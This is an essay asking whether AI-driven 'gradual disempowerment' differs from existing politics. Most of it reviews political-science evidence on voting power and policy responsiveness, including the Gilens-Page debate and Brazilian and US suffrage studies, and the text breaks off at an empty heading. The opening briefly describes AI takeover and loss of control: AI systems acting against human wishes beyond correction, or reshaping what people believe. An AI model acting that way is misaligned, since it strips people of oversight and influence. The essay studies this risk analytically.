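# Human disempowerment by markets, bureaucracies and AI: a new risk or existing politics

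## What it means for people to have or lose power

Human disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to command resources or influence the outcomes that shape their lives. Conquest, debt and dictatorship have disempowered people throughout recorded history, but the term now comes up mostly in debates about artificial intelligence. Some researchers worry that companies, governments and households will hand more and more tasks to AI systems that do them better or more cheaply, until people have little say in the economy, the culture or the state. This process, which they call gradual disempowerment, could happen without a coup or a coordinated plan, unlike a sudden loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop or correct them.

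Those who hold the new-risk view think such a loss would differ in kind from earlier ones. They reason that institutions treat people tolerably because governments and firms need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that AI could remove that need. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, though he grants that "regular people already don't have much effective sway". He thinks the sway they do have rests on their ability to vote, strike, rebel or simply not turn up for work if rulers push them too far. Even a badly governed population has that hold over its rulers, but it would have much less if nobody needed its labour.

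People who hold the existing-politics view reply that societies already work this way. Suppose most citizens of a democracy want a particular company to switch off a data centre. Property law, courts and legislative procedure may stop them, and would delay even a very large majority. Markets set rents and wages that no voter chose. Companies ignored laws, and a few people held most of the power, long before language models existed. On this view, AI is another tool for people who already have power, and warnings that "humanity" will lose control ignore the question of which humans had control before.

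Three separate claims make up this view:

- Ordinary people never had much power. The evidence here comes from research on whose wishes policy follows, such as Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's study of the United States.
- Impersonal systems already rule. Markets and bureaucracies produce results that no single person chooses, and everybody has to adapt to them.
- AI adds nothing new in kind. It may speed up or deepen old inequalities of power, but it does not create a new sort of loss.

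A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. Mowshowitz accepts a good deal of the claim about ordinary people and rejects the claim about AI. There is also some tension within the view, since a market that compels even the rich leaves them less control over what happens. And if ordinary people have only a little power, the kind of power they have matters a great deal, because some kinds would survive the arrival of capable AI better than others.

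### Kinds of power

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise would not. Power-over does not always disempower the people under it. A basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but the players consent and the coach works for their benefit, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. Bales uses "domination" only for illegitimate power-over.

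If one party dominates, another is dominated by definition, but one party can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer grows rich and can do more, and the patients can do more too. Bales uses this difference to criticise the argument that humans must lose power because AI systems will gain it. The usual case for expecting AI systems to gain power concerns power-to, while the idea that one side's gain is another's loss applies to domination. The argument therefore needs another premise, for instance that the systems would take resources people need or would use their abilities to control people.

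Power-over also comes in less visible forms. Political scientists describe three faces of it, which a smoky factory in a small town can illustrate. Robert Dahl looked at who wins open disagreements, as when residents propose a clean-air rule, the factory's owner objects, and the council votes the rule down. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in the 1960s that this approach misses conflicts that never come into the open. If councillors keep the rule off the agenda because they expect the owner to threaten to leave, a researcher who counts votes will miss the owner's influence. Steven Lukes added in the 1970s that power can also shape what people want. Residents who grew up hearing that smoke means jobs may never want a clean-air rule.

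Studies of recorded decisions therefore tend to miss some of the owner's power. But it is harder to establish that the owner set the agenda or shaped what residents wanted, because researchers must say what residents would have asked for under other conditions, and they can easily substitute their own opinions. Bales notes that AI systems could also steer a civilisation indirectly, by changing what people believe and want.

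Bales uses these tools to distinguish three senses of human disempowerment. Domination, on the broad definition, exists even when the stronger party doesn't use its power. Incapacitation is a loss of the power-to that a good life requires, such as the ability to get food and shelter, form friendships and do something meaningful. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence, as a species, over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales developed these senses for a takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power, but the definitions don't require a seizure.

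Humans could live well and still lose their collective influence. Bales imagines humans who keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society here while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. These humans have no say in the broadest course of events. The reverse is common in history. A dictator's subjects live under domination and often in poverty, but a human still makes the decisions, and Bales explicitly counts the whims of a single human dictator as human influence. Much of the evidence for the existing-politics view concerns how little most people could do about the decisions of a few others, so it has no direct bearing on whether all humans together could lose their influence.

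### Getting what one wants and causing it

People sometimes get the policy they want without having helped bring it about. Congruence is the degree to which policy matches a group's wishes, whatever the cause, while responsiveness is the degree to which those wishes cause policy to change. Bartels (2023), in *Measuring Political Inequality*, makes the same distinction but calls the causal side "influence", following earlier theorists who understood power as a causal link from what an actor wants to what happens. If poor citizens get policies they like only because richer citizens happen to like them too, congruence is high, but responsiveness to the poor may be zero. Bartels notes that scholars sometimes call this "democracy by coincidence".

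*"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation* (Matsusaka, 2025) uses an example to show how much congruence and responsiveness can differ. Two places both have a minimum wage of $11. In the first, citizens used to want $10 and now want $11, and the government does nothing. In the second, citizens used to want $8 and now want $9, and the government raises the wage to $12. The first government did not respond at all to the change in opinion, yet its citizens have exactly the wage they want. The second raised the wage by as much as opinion rose, but the wage is still $3 more than its citizens want.

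Matsusaka then checked whether responsiveness and congruence go together in practice. He took 33 American state laws that opponents had forced to a referendum and compared 4,192 legislators' votes with the votes of their own districts on the same law. Legislators sided with their district's majority, which is the measure of congruence, 66 per cent of the time, against the 50 per cent that random voting would produce. He measured responsiveness by how much more likely a legislator was to vote yes as support in the district rose. Across 66 combinations of law and legislative chamber, responsiveness accounted for only 0.6 per cent of the variation in congruence. North Dakota's senate was the most responsive of all on a 2015 law, but agreed with district majorities only 35.6 per cent of the time. Laws that reach a referendum are more contentious than most, so the 66 per cent may not carry over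 to ordinary legislation, but the lack of a link between the two measures is harder to dismiss.

*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) found the same gap using opinion surveys. Across 39 policies, state policy was highly responsive to opinion on the issue, yet it agreed with the majority only half the time. Both can be true because policies can be more liberal wherever voters are more liberal and still differ from what the majority wants in many states.

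A slope is also weaker evidence than it looks, because something else may move both opinion and policy. Bartels gives the example of defence budgets, where a foreign threat can increase public support for military spending and also persuade officials to spend more, even if they never look at a poll. The claim that ordinary people are powerless is about whether their opinions influence policy, so showing that policies are popular or unpopular does not settle it.

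### One voter and many voters

A familiar argument for powerlessness starts from the single vote, which almost never decides anything. The arithmetic is worth doing. Let a million voters choose between two candidates, each by tossing a fair coin. One vote decides the result only if the rest split evenly. The count for either candidate averages N/2, or 500,000, with a standard deviation of √N/2, or 500. The bell curve that approximates such counts has a height of 1/(σ√(2π)) at its centre, where σ is the standard deviation, and putting in σ = √N/2 gives

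P(one vote decides) ≈ √(2/(πN)).

For N = 1,000,000 this comes to about 0.0008, or roughly 1 in 1,250.

If 10,000 of the million voters agree to vote together while the other 990,000 still toss coins, that one per cent of the electorate decides almost every election, although any of its members alone would decide only about one in 1,250. The coin-tossers' lead for one candidate has a standard deviation of about 995 votes. To outvote the bloc, they would need a lead of more than 10,000, or about ten standard deviations, which practically never happens. Even a bloc of 1,000 would decide about two elections in three.

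Part of this power is taken from other voters. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, gives the example of a nine-member committee in which each member votes by coin toss. With no blocs, each member has a 0.273 chance of casting the deciding vote. If five of them agree to vote as their own majority prefers, the chance rises to 0.375 for each of the five and drops to zero for the other four, and the average across the committee falls to 0.208. This is close to the existing-politics view of lobbies and parties, in which organised groups gain power by taking it from the unorganised.

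Real voters do not toss coins, and assuming that they do badly distorts estimates of voting power. The assumption implies that large elections almost always end in a near tie, with a typical margin of about a tenth of a percentage point in an electorate of a million. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) compared that prediction with American presidential results, state by state, from 1960 to 2000. Under coin-tossing, percentage margins should shrink in proportion to N to the power −0.5, where N is the number of voters. The best-fitting exponent was −0.16, so large states had margins only slightly narrower than small ones. Other American and European elections showed much the same pattern. Margins stay wide because events such as a recession or a scandal shift millions of voters at once. Removing national swings from the data and shuffling districts between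 states at random changed the exponent to −0.494, almost exactly the coin-toss value. In real elections, then, the chance that one vote decides the result falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, much faster than the 1/√N that coin-tossing implies.

Suppose that, in the million-voter example, forecasters expect an even race, with a standard error of three percentage points on each candidate's share. One vote now decides the result with a probability of about 1 in 75,000, and the bloc of 10,000 with a probability of about 13 per cent. The bloc's near-certainty of deciding the result came from the coin-flip assumption, but the bloc is still about ten thousand times as likely to decide it as a lone voter.

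A single vote is less likely to be decisive in an actual election. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) used state forecasts from a week before the 2008 presidential election to estimate that the average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it. The chance was highest, at about 1 in 10 million, in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado.

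The chance that one vote decides an election is small, but in many elections it has a lower bound. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, reports a short proof of this by the philosopher Toby Ord. If the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak, the chance is at least about 2p/N, where p is the underdog's chance of winning and N is the number of voters. With a million voters and an underdog at 10 per cent, that is 1 in 5 million. The proof covers single-stage elections with an honest count, so it does not apply to the Electoral College, and a presidential voter in a safe state such as California has a far smaller chance. Ord adds that, where the proof applies, the number of people the result affects grows with N while the chance of deciding it shrinks only as 1/N, so the expected effect of one vote on everybody's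 welfare need not vanish as the electorate grows.

The calculation assumes that ten thousand people with the same grievance have formed a bloc, but they may fail to find one another, agree on a demand or stick to it. It still shows why the public's power cannot be inferred from the power of a single vote. In a committee of a hundred that votes 90 to 10, no member could have changed the result alone, but 41 of the majority could have reversed it by switching together. One person's influence is tiny in any large electorate, even one whose members jointly decide everything, so that small influence does not show that people together have none.

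## Whether policy follows the wishes of ordinary people

Voters who act together could have a lot of power, but whether they have it in practice is an empirical question. The best-known negative answer is from the political scientists Gilens and Page, who concluded in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) that average Americans have "little or no independent influence" on federal policy. After the paper came out, news outlets began to ask whether the United States was an oligarchy. If Gilens and Page are right, ordinary Americans had little influence over policy to lose even before AI.

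### How Gilens and Page measured influence

Gilens and his assistants collected 1,779 questions that pollsters had asked national samples between 1981 and 2002, each about a specific change in federal policy. For every question, they estimated how many people at different points in the income distribution favoured the change. In the study, the 50th percentile represents the average citizen and the 90th represents economic elites. The team then searched news reports, government data and other records to see whether the government had made the change within four years.

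They also recorded where 43 powerful lobbies and industries stood on each proposal. The measure for a proposal is

ln(supporters + 1) − ln(opponents + 1),

where a group that leans only somewhat to one side counts as half a group. The logarithms make the eleventh group on a side matter less than the second.

Gilens and Page tested each of the three predictors on its own and then put them all into one model. Every predictor runs from 0 to 1, so its coefficient is roughly how much the probability of adoption rises when the predictor goes from its lowest value to its highest.

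| Predictor | Alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens (50th percentile) | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites (90th percentile) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

On their own, the wishes of average citizens predict policy fairly well. When the model also includes the wishes of affluent people and interest groups, the coefficient for average citizens drops to 0.03, with a standard error of 0.08, so it could easily be zero. In this model, a proposal has an 18 per cent chance of adoption if one in five affluent people favour it and a 45 per cent chance if four in five do. For average citizens, the chance stays near 30 per cent whether few or most of them favour the change.

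Average citizens still got many policies they wanted, because they often agreed with the affluent. Where the two groups disagreed, they did not always split along party lines. In *Economic Inequality and Political Power* (2012), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, Gilens listed what would change if policy reflected all Americans' preferences equally. Taxes would be more progressive, unemployment benefits higher and business regulation stronger, but there would also be more trade protection, more prayer in public life and less access to abortion.

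Organised groups did not represent public opinion either. The correlation between their net position and average opinion was 0.04, and it was slightly negative for business groups alone. A typical business group had about as much influence as a typical mass-membership group such as a union, but roughly twice as many business groups were active on a typical issue.

Nobody in these data found it easy to change policy. When 80 per cent of the public wanted a change, it happened about 43 per cent of the time. Even proposals with strong support from both the affluent and the interest groups passed only 56 per cent of the time. Gilens and Page attribute this status-quo bias to federalism, the separation of powers, a two-chamber Congress and the chambers' rules. The political scientist Omar Bashir later split the figures by income and found that changes favoured by at least 80 per cent of median-income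 respondents passed 47 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for changes with that much support among the affluent. The obstacles therefore frustrate rich and middle-income people almost equally, which fits the idea of rule by impersonal systems better than the idea of rule by the rich. The same obstacles also help the public to block changes it dislikes.

### Why the two groups are hard to separate

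The drop from 0.64 to 0.03 depends on telling apart two sets of opinions that are nearly the same. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between the raw figures for the 50th and 90th percentiles.

To estimate the influence of average citizens, the regression holds affluent opinion fixed and looks at whether adoption still varies with average opinion. But affluent opinion accounts for 0.94², or 88 per cent, of the variation in average opinion, so the estimate has to come from the remaining 12 per cent. With two predictors whose correlation is r, the standard error of each coefficient is larger than it would be with unrelated predictors by a factor of

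1/√(1 − r²).

At r = 0.94, this factor is about 2.9. The model gives a good estimate of the two groups' combined influence, but a much less precise estimate of how that influence is divided between them.

Errors in measuring opinion can bias an estimate, while a large standard error only makes it imprecise. Suppose that both groups have the same influence, with a true coefficient of 1 each, and that their opinions have a correlation of 0.94. The survey measures affluent opinion perfectly but adds random noise to average opinion, with a tenth of the variance of the opinions themselves. The regression will then give the affluent a coefficient of about 1.43 and average citizens one of about 0.54, because it attributes some of average citizens' influence to the group whose opinions are measured more accurately. Elkjær and Klitgaard (2021), in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*,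 report that the political scientist James Stimson raised this worry because richer people tend to know more about politics, so surveys may measure their opinions with less error. Gilens, however, found similar amounts of error at every income level he checked.

Survey error can also push both groups' answers the same way, for instance when a loaded question raises support in both. Gilens and Page estimated this shared error by comparing similar questions from the same year, and removed it. The correlation between the two groups' opinions fell from 0.94 to 0.78, so the share of variation in average opinion not explained by the other group's opinion rose from 12 to 39 per cent. They report that the model gives implausible coefficients without the correction.

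Bashir doubted that the method could separate the groups even at a correlation of 0.78. He generated artificial data sets in which average citizens had substantial influence, with a coefficient of 0.41, and ran a similar regression on them. In more than 20 per cent of the data sets, the estimate for average citizens was still 0.05 or less. He also pointed out that the published model's three predictors together account for only 7.4 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and changes that neither income group favoured still happened 23 per cent of the time.

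Gilens replied that a high correlation between predictors makes estimates less precise but does not bias them, and that a standard error of 0.08 is small enough to distinguish 0.03 from 0.76. He also found two problems in the simulation. Bashir had turned a continuous outcome into a yes-or-no one, which lowered the true coefficient from 0.41 to about 0.30. He had also kept only those data sets in which each predictor, taken alone, gave a result close to the published one. That left about 2,500 of some 50,000 data sets, with an average coefficient of 0.11. When Gilens ran the simulation without these two steps, fewer than 1 per cent of the estimates were near zero.

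This answers the simulation well, but it assumes that the correction for shared error is right. Enns finds that the published result changes a good deal with the size of that correction, and thinks that Gilens and Page almost certainly corrected too much. If the true correlation is nearer 0.94, the small standard error is much less reassuring. The low explanatory power is a weaker objection, because yes-or-no outcomes are hard to predict, and Gilens and Page suggest that better measures of the wealthy and of lobbying would explain more. Still, the model leaves out most of what decides whether a given policy passes.

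### Getting policies by coincidence

In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns argues that the middle class does not vote out the politicians who supposedly ignore it because average citizens who get most of what they want may not notice whether they caused it. His term "coincidental representation" means the same as "democracy by coincidence".

Enns points out that two groups can support proposals to different degrees and still rank them in the same order. Policy can then match the wishes of both groups even if politicians listen to only one, which researchers had assumed could not happen when levels of support differed. In his example, 72 per cent of middle-income people want more school funding and 52 per cent want a higher minimum wage, compared with 60 and 40 per cent of high-income people. The groups are 12 points apart on both proposals, but a politician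 with time to pass only one would choose school funding whichever group she listened to.

In Gilens's data, middle and high earners differed by more than ten points on only 18 per cent of the questions, and even on those the correlation between their views was 0.68. Enns calculated each of these proposals' chance of passing if policymakers had ignored the affluent and followed the middle class. About two-thirds of the predictions fell within the margin of error around the predictions based on affluent opinion, though the margins were wide, which makes overlap more likely.

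In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, Gilens (2015) answered that he had often noted both how influence and congruence overlap and how they differ. He called coincidental representation a "pale, counterfeit, simulacrum of democracy". He also reported that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle class to see policies they strongly favoured become law. Enns replied that this comparison used about 5 per cent of the questions, and that treating the two groups equally on those questions would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004.

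Enns may be right about how satisfied people were, but Gilens's distinction matters more for a question about power. People who get their way because richer people agree with them have no means of their own to keep getting it if those richer people change their minds.

In *When do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien looked only at open disagreements. Majorities of middle-income and affluent people took opposite sides on about one question in ten, 185 in all. The affluent got their way on 53 per cent of these and middle-income people on 47 per cent. Branham told Reason (*No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*) that this difference was not statistically significant. But with only 185 cases, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so the figures are consistent with both an even contest and a 60 to 40 advantage for the rich.

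Bowman (2020), in *Do the Affluent Override Average Americans?*, tried 22 definitions of disagreement and concluded that win rates are an unreliable measure of influence. Status-quo bias, for example, can distort them. Suppose that nobody's wishes matter and a third of all proposals pass. A group that opposes the change in 60 per cent of disagreements will win two-thirds of those and one-third of the rest, or 53 per cent overall, without having any influence. In Gilens's data, as Bashir noted, average citizens preferred the status quo more often than the affluent did. If policy ignored both groups, average citizens should therefore have won more than half the time. They won only 47 per cent, which suggests that the affluent had a somewhat larger advantage than the raw figures imply.

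Party can matter more than income. Enns found that policy from 1999 to 2004, when Republicans controlled most of the federal government, followed the wishes of strong Republicans, with a coefficient of 0.79. The coefficient for strong Democrats was 0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Strong partisans also disagreed with each other far more than income groups did, so the losing side rarely got what it wanted just because the winning side wanted it too. Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019), in *The Party or the Purse?*, studied 49 Senate votes from 2001 to 2015 and concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent. Senators mostly vote the way their own party's supporters want, and Republican supporters are richer on average. People whose party is out of office lose influence, but the next election can reverse that.

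### The same pattern from different causes

Gilens had reached a similar conclusion with a simpler method in his book *Affluence and Influence* (2012). Because the opinions of different income groups overlap, he kept only the questions on which two groups differed by more than ten points. The poor (10th income percentile) and the affluent (90th) differed by that much on 723 questions. On these questions, support among the affluent predicted whether a policy was adopted (coefficient 0.46), but support among the poor did not (0.02).

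Enns argued in 2026 that the selection itself could have produced this contrast. He divided the 723 questions into proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did and proposals that the poor liked more. Within each set, proposals with more support among the poor were more likely to be adopted. This relationship disappeared when he combined the sets, an example of Simpson's paradox, because the proposals that the affluent liked more passed more often overall but tended to have little support among the poor.

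An invented example makes the effect easier to see. All the figures are percentages.

| Who likes the proposal more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30 | 50 | 35 |
| The affluent | 50 | 70 | 45 |
| The poor | 50 | 30 | 25 |
| The poor | 70 | 50 | 35 |

In the top two rows, a proposal with 20 points more support among the poor is 10 points more likely to be adopted, and the same is true in the bottom two. Across the whole table, though, the average chance of adoption is 35 per cent whether 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the poor support a proposal. Someone who looked only at the combined data would conclude that the poor have no influence.

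That conclusion might still be correct, but the four rows cannot show whether it is, because two different accounts would produce exactly this table. In the first, policymakers ignore the poor, and a proposal's chance of adoption is 10 points plus half the level of support among the affluent. In the second, policymakers listen to both groups equally, and the chance is 5 points plus a quarter of each group's support, with 10 extra points for proposals that the affluent like more. Those extra points might come from business lobbies that happen to favour the same proposals.

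Real disagreements vary in size, which helps a little, but Enns's simulations suggest it does not help enough. He generated 1,000 data sets in which the poor and the affluent had equal influence and proposals that the affluent preferred got a general advantage. Gilens's method gave coefficients of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, close to the published figures. Enns then corrected for the paradox by matching the two sets of proposals on their level of support. With equal influence, the corrected coefficients were 0.30 for the poor and 0.34 for the affluent. When he simulated a government that followed only the affluent, they were 0.31 and 0.32, and when it followed only the poor, both were 0.31. He concludes that these data cannot establish either that policy ignores low and middle earners or that it responds to them.

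Other researchers had used the same kind of selection to study men and women, and found that policy ignored women's wishes or even went against them. Women are more than half of the American population and vote at higher rates than men, so this result is hard to believe. It disappeared after Enns corrected for the paradox. The result for women adds to the doubt that his simulations raise about the method.

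Proposals that the affluent prefer are generally more likely to pass, and this still needs an explanation. Enns doubts that it benefits the affluent. In 1986, 17 per cent of the affluent and 6 per cent of the poor wanted to cut Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, by $700 million. The cut counts as something the affluent preferred because more of them supported it, but 83 per cent of them did not, so a better chance of passing would not have benefited them. He also thinks it implausible that politicians track the difference between the two groups' opinions, since they rarely have such data.

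In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman argues against Enns that most readers already took Gilens to mean roughly that policies the affluent prefer have a better chance. He thinks they understood "politicians listen to rich people" as a relative statement, and doubts that the political conclusion changes much. Enns replies that many readers took the statement literally, and that if policymakers ignored most voters, there would be nothing the public could do. The two disagree less than it seems, because Enns is disputing the claim that ordinary people have no influence, while Gelman is defending the claim that the rich have more.

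Since Enns thinks the income groups are too alike to separate, he also compared the public as a whole with the interest groups, whose positions had almost no correlation with public opinion. The coefficients were 3.11 for public opinion, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups, and the difference between the first two is within the margin of error. These figures can't be compared with those of Gilens and Page, because they come from a different kind of model. The result is evidence that lobbies do not decide everything by themselves. It is weaker evidence that ordinary people have power, because the opinion of the whole public has a correlation of 0.95 with that of the affluent, so a government that listened only to affluent citizens would also appear to follow the public.

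None of these analyses includes the very rich. The 90th percentile meant a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. By 2022 it was about $155,000, which Enns compares to the income of two married schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. Gilens and Page treat this group as a stand-in for the wealthy. They cite a survey with 13 policy questions in which the opinions of the top 2 per cent of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10 per cent, but at only 0.69 with those of the average respondent. They reason that if even moderately affluent people have measurable influence, the truly wealthy must have more. Enns rejects the stand-in but agrees that influence probably rises steeply towards the top. He raises the possibility that billionaires and the largest companies get their way even when the middle class and the merely affluent both oppose them, which a comparison of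 the 50th and 90th percentiles would miss.

### Other legislatures and other countries

Elkjær and Klitgaard collected 1,163 estimates from 25 studies and found that, on the whole, political outcomes followed the preferences of the rich more closely than those of the poor, but that the gap was smaller in the United States than in other developed democracies. If money in politics explained this gap, it should be largest in the United States, where inequality is high and private donors pay for campaigns.

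Elkjær and Klitgaard also found that the gap did not differ significantly between policy areas, or between specific measures and general ones. If money explained the gap, we would expect it to be larger on economic policy, which rich people care about most, and on technical measures, which lobbyists can influence more easily because few voters notice them. The researchers think this suggests a cause that works in much the same way everywhere. Politicians might respond to people who vote, for instance, and poorer people vote less. Or surveys might measure poorer people's wishes less accurately, in which case part of the gap would be measurement error.

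Studies that put several income groups into one regression found much bigger gaps in influence than studies that gave each group its own. This could be because closely related opinions distort the combined models, or because separate models credit poorer groups with influence that belongs to the rich. Averaging the thousand estimates does not remove the problem, since most of them share it.

Individual studies of other countries are as divided as the American ones. Researchers who applied Gilens's approach to Germany and the Netherlands got results much like his. Peters and Ensink in 2015, and Bartels later, found that the rich have outsized influence on social spending in affluent, mostly European democracies. But Mads Elkjær and Torben Iversen argue that the standard set-up in such work favours the rich, and they find with a different comparative method that the middle class dominates.

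Studies of American legislatures also disagree. In an earlier study, Bartels found that senators' votes responded most to affluent constituents and not at all to poor ones. Yosef Bhatti and Robert Erikson repeated the analysis with much larger samples and could not find the difference. Eric Brunner, Stephen Ross and Ebonya Washington used ballots instead of polls, comparing California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how the state's poorest and richest neighbourhoods had voted on the same proposals. They found that lower income did not mean less representation. Ballots avoid some of the survey error that makes the national data hard to interpret, so this finding deserves more weight than the study's size suggests, though California may be unusual.

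### What opinion surveys leave out

All the survey-based studies are limited to proposals that pollsters asked about. Gilens and Page point out that their list is broader than what Congress seriously considers. A popular idea that officials refuse to discuss still counts as a failure in their data, so the study captures some of the power to control the agenda. But it misses ideas that never reached a pollster, and it includes few narrow measures, such as a tax break for one or two companies, where a lobby may win because nobody opposes it. Both gaps probably hide influence by elites and organised groups.

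The list also leaves out some of the public's power. A plan to abolish state pensions might never reach a pollster because every official knows that voters would punish its sponsor. Gilens and Page discuss a related idea from the political scientist V. O. Key, that politicians try to anticipate how voters will later judge the results of their policies. They say they could not test it because nobody has good data on people's underlying interests, as opposed to their stated preferences. If politicians avoid proposing the most hated policies, a study of the remaining proposals will underestimate how much politicians fear the public.

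Powerful groups may shape what ordinary people want. Average and affluent Americans agree on most policies, which is good for average citizens according to the argument from coincidence. But interest groups and politicians work hard to shape opinion, and Gilens and Page note that success in doing so might explain this agreement. Inequality has risen since the 1970s, yet support for redistribution among low and middle earners has largely moved in parallel with support among the wealthy. Enns suggests that political messages may be so uniform, or existing power so entrenched, that people who would gain most from government help do not think of their own interests when answering polls. They might also care about things other than money, and data on stated wishes cannot distinguish these explanations.

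The existing-politics view requires only that ordinary people have much less influence than they should have according to democratic theory. The evidence fits this claim reasonably well. The affluent probably have some advantage, the very rich may have a large one that nobody has measured, and even big majorities often fail to get the changes they want. The stronger claim, that ordinary people have no influence to lose, rests mainly on a coefficient of 0.03 that changes with the correction for survey error.

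Even if that coefficient were exactly right, it would measure only people's power to get particular proposals adopted. Mowshowitz's argument is about the power people have over their rulers because they can strike or rebel. That power may be greatest when nobody even proposes the policies that would provoke them, so a population could lose nearly every policy dispute in Gilens's data and still have it.

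## When votes and public pressure change outcomes

Ordinary people's influence is hard to measure from opinion surveys, because rich and poor people mostly want the same things. Another method is to find a group whose votes suddenly began to count and see whether policy then moved towards what it wanted. If the votes began to count for reasons unrelated to the policy, researchers call the event a natural experiment, because it resembles a medical trial in which chance decides who gets the drug.

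### New voters and children's health

American women gained the vote at different times in different states, until the Nineteenth Amendment extended it to the whole country in 1920. *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller 2008) used these differences in timing to study how suffrage affected child deaths. Legislators changed their behaviour almost as soon as a state passed a suffrage law, and local spending on public health jumped. The money paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns, soon after bacteriologists had worked out how infections spread. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 per cent, or about 20,000 fewer deaths a year nationwide.

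After states gave women the vote, child deaths fell only from infectious diseases that better hygiene can prevent, and health spending jumped just after the suffrage laws passed. States that adopted suffrage early may also have been richer or better run, which might have saved children anyway. But rising incomes would probably have reduced other causes of death too, and would not have made health spending jump just then.

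Some effects of suffrage may have lasted for decades. Bhalotra, Clarke and colleagues studied the arrival in 1937 of sulfa drugs, the first antibiotics, which could treat infections after childbirth. Women in every state had a legal right to vote by 1920, but after the drugs arrived, maternal deaths fell more in the states that had granted it earlier. The researchers suggest that a longer history of women in politics may have made the new treatment more acceptable.

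The second natural experiment comes from Brazil, where voters in the early 1990s had to write a candidate's name or five-digit number on a paper ballot with only written instructions. Nearly a quarter of adults could not read or write a simple note, and voters in the state of São Paulo had 1,265 candidates for the state legislature to choose from in 1998. Officials threw out many ballots that were blank or wrongly filled in. The electoral authority then introduced a voting machine with a keypad like a telephone's, which showed the candidate's photograph and warned voters who typed a number that did not exist. The authority mainly wanted faster counting, but wasted votes also fell, which the machine's head designer later called "a surprise".

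In 1998 Brazil had too few electronic voting machines for the whole country, so only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters got them. *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara, 2015) compares municipalities just above this cutoff with those just below it, which should have been alike in everything except voting method. In elections to state legislatures, the machines reduced blank and invalid votes by more than 10 per cent of turnout, and by more where illiteracy was higher. Turnout did not change, so the people whose votes now counted had already been going to the polls. Left-wing parties' share of the vote rose.

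Fujiwara also compared whole states to see whether this changed state governments' health spending. Suppose 80 per cent of voters in one state live above the cutoff, and 30 per cent in another. Those voters switched to machines between the 1994 and 1998 elections, and the remaining 20 per cent in the first state and 70 per cent in the second switched by 2002. If the machines increased health spending, it should have risen more in the first state after the 1998 election and more in the second after the 2002 election.

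Health spending followed this pattern. It is hard to think of another cause, because it would have to raise health spending more in the first kind of state after one election and more in the second kind after the next. Fujiwara estimates that counting the votes of about a tenth of the electorate raised health care's share of state budgets by 3.4 percentage points, which increased health spending by 34 per cent over eight years. Among uneducated mothers, the share who had more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 points, and the share of babies born weighing less than 2.5 kilograms fell by half a point. He found no such effects among more educated mothers, who are more likely to use private doctors.

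*Free or fair elections?*, a study of the same reform, finds that the machines also stopped people from adding votes to the tally sheets after the polls closed, though they made voting twice a relatively more attractive way to cheat. Some of the change in spending may therefore be due to more honest counting.

Once these poorer Brazilians' ballots counted, state governments began to spend more on services they used, without these voters having to organise, strike or hire a lobbyist. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that ordinary people's votes have no effect on policy. But both studies measure what happens when a group goes from few effective votes to many, and an established electorate may have less influence than their results suggest. Public health was also a favourable case, since it does not directly threaten anybody's property or business. Fujiwara notes that research on democracy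 and redistribution is contradictory overall, and that some economists have found no difference between the policies of democracies and autocracies.

### Opinion and state policy over eight decades

Most adults already have the vote, so it matters whether policy also follows voters' views when the electorate stays the same. Caughey and Warshaw (2017), in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, used opinion polls and US state laws from 1936 to 2014 and found that the liberalism of a state's residents predicts how its policies change afterwards, on economic issues and especially on social ones. Looking at later changes avoids some of the problems of comparing opinion and policy at a single moment.

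Large shifts in policy build up from small changes over many years. Suppose that each year a state closes 5 per cent (an invented figure) of the remaining gap between its policy and what its residents want. It would close less than a fifth of the original gap in four years, but almost four-fifths in thirty. Gilens and Page's four-year limit would miss much of a response this slow.

Caughey and Warshaw found that changes in party control explain only a fraction of the response to what voters want. Much of it seems to come from officials already in office, who adapt their positions. This fits V. O. Key's idea that politicians anticipate voters' reactions. If an official changes course to avoid losing an election, voters have had influence even if no seat changes hands.

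Direct democracy and campaign finance rules made no apparent difference to how closely policy followed opinion. If donors' money were the main obstacle, stricter rules should have helped, although the rules may have been too weak to matter. Caughey and Warshaw call their overall findings reassuring, but they studied the public as a whole, so their result does not show that poorer residents have as much influence as richer ones.

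### How much influence people think they have

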